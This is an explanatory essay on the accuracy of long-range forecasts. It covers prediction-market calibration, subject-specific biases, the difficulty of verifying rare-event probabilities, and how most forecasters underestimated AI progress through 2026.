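The best evidence on how accurate human forecasts are over longer periods comes from a 2026 *PNAS* study by Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. They collected 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects and made from a few hours to a few years ahead. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

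*The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, adds that the crowds were well calibrated early, when information was scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at discrimination, or telling events that would happen from events that would not.

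An AI system that is well calibrated ten years ahead may still be of little practical use. Suppose 40% of events happen. Early on, the crowd gives half the events a 50% chance and the other half 30%, and later it gives the same two halves 75% and 5%. If both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the Brier score improves from 0.23 to about 0.12. The early forecasts correctly reflect how little anyone knows at that point, but someone choosing between two plans would learn much less from them.

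The study provides little evidence about forecasts over decades, since all its questions opened and resolved within ten years. The first quarter of a short contract's life may also be only a day or two.

Gilead and colleagues also found consistent errors on some of the most important subjects. The crowds overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Because these errors can cancel out, a crowd can still be well calibrated overall. If conflicts given a 20% chance happen 15% of the time and election events given a 20% chance happen 25% of the time, an equal mix of the two will happen 20% of the time, and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated.

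*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found similar patterns in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the time left until resolution, the subject, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. A single correction for all long-range prices would therefore be wrong for many subjects.

These errors matter for AI systems too, because many of them see the crowd's price before they answer. A system that copied an exaggerated price on a war question would repeat the error. Correcting the price would improve its score on actual outcomes but lower its score if the organizer graded it on how closely it matched the crowd.

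### Rare events

Whether a cheap precaution is worth taking can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, but the two forecasts get almost the same expected Brier score. If the true probability is 3%, forecasting 1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004.

The alternative is to count how often events with a forecast of 1% happen. If the forecast is p₀ and the true probability is p₁, the number of independent questions needed to detect the error is roughly

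n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

with the same 5% significance standard and 80% power as before:

| Forecast | True probability | Questions needed | Events expected if the forecast is right | Events expected if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 290 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 2,900 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

Both tests require distinguishing a count of about three events from one of about nine, and when the events are ten times as rare, collecting that many takes ten times as many questions. Metaculus scored 297 questions in spring 2026. Running the easier test once would have required practically all of that season's questions to be about 1% events, and the harder test would have required ten such seasons.

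ForecastBench has many more questions with near-certain answers, and the million crowd forecasts have even more. A forecaster who is right about unlikely sports results and share prices may still be wrong about unlikely wars. The questions also have to be independent, but disasters such as bank failures often share a cause.

A single disease outbreak reveals little about whether a probability forecast was accurate. In May 2026, after news of hantavirus on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By the time Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* appeared, the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded. The article reports that researchers doubt how well markets forecast outbreaks. The fall suggests that the first price was an overreaction,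 but a year without a pandemic would be compatible with either figure. Checking the accuracy of such prices would take dozens of similar scares, and a health agency has to decide how to respond to this one without that evidence.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Many people have made checkable long-range forecasts about AI, and good general forecasters have done badly at them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

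| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
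| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in math. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the one about the equations that describe fluid flow.

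One likely reason is that habits that work in tournaments failed here. Most tournament questions resolve No, so leaning toward the status quo usually improves accuracy. In AI, however, the status quo was a steady rate of growth. Todd says many of his early forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and a return to the slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly. General optimism about technology would not have reliably corrected these errors, since the crowds in the *PNAS* study overestimated technological events.

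Some experts reply that nothing has gone wrong, because even well-calibrated forecasters sometimes miss. If they give each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. The four misses in the table are also weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent misses would be. They all depend on how fast AI improves, so one surprise about its speed could have caused all four.

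The reply is right that one miss can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but it is still evidence about whom to trust. Suppose a rival had given the Millennium problem a 50% chance of being solved. The solution was ten times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the 5% forecast, so someone who had thought the rival 10% likely to be right should now raise that to about 53%. Alexander also says the same mistake has recurred every year, which is harder to put down to luck.

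Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his own panel, expected a score below the survey's median forecast even at the end of 2026. The survey's respondents did underestimate Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress, which has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, according to the latest estimate Todd cites. But its revenue forecast of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, as Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

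Skill at forecasting AI does not seem to carry over to other subjects either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's earlier set of predictions. The technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so people who were right about its capabilities may predict poorly what governments will do about it.
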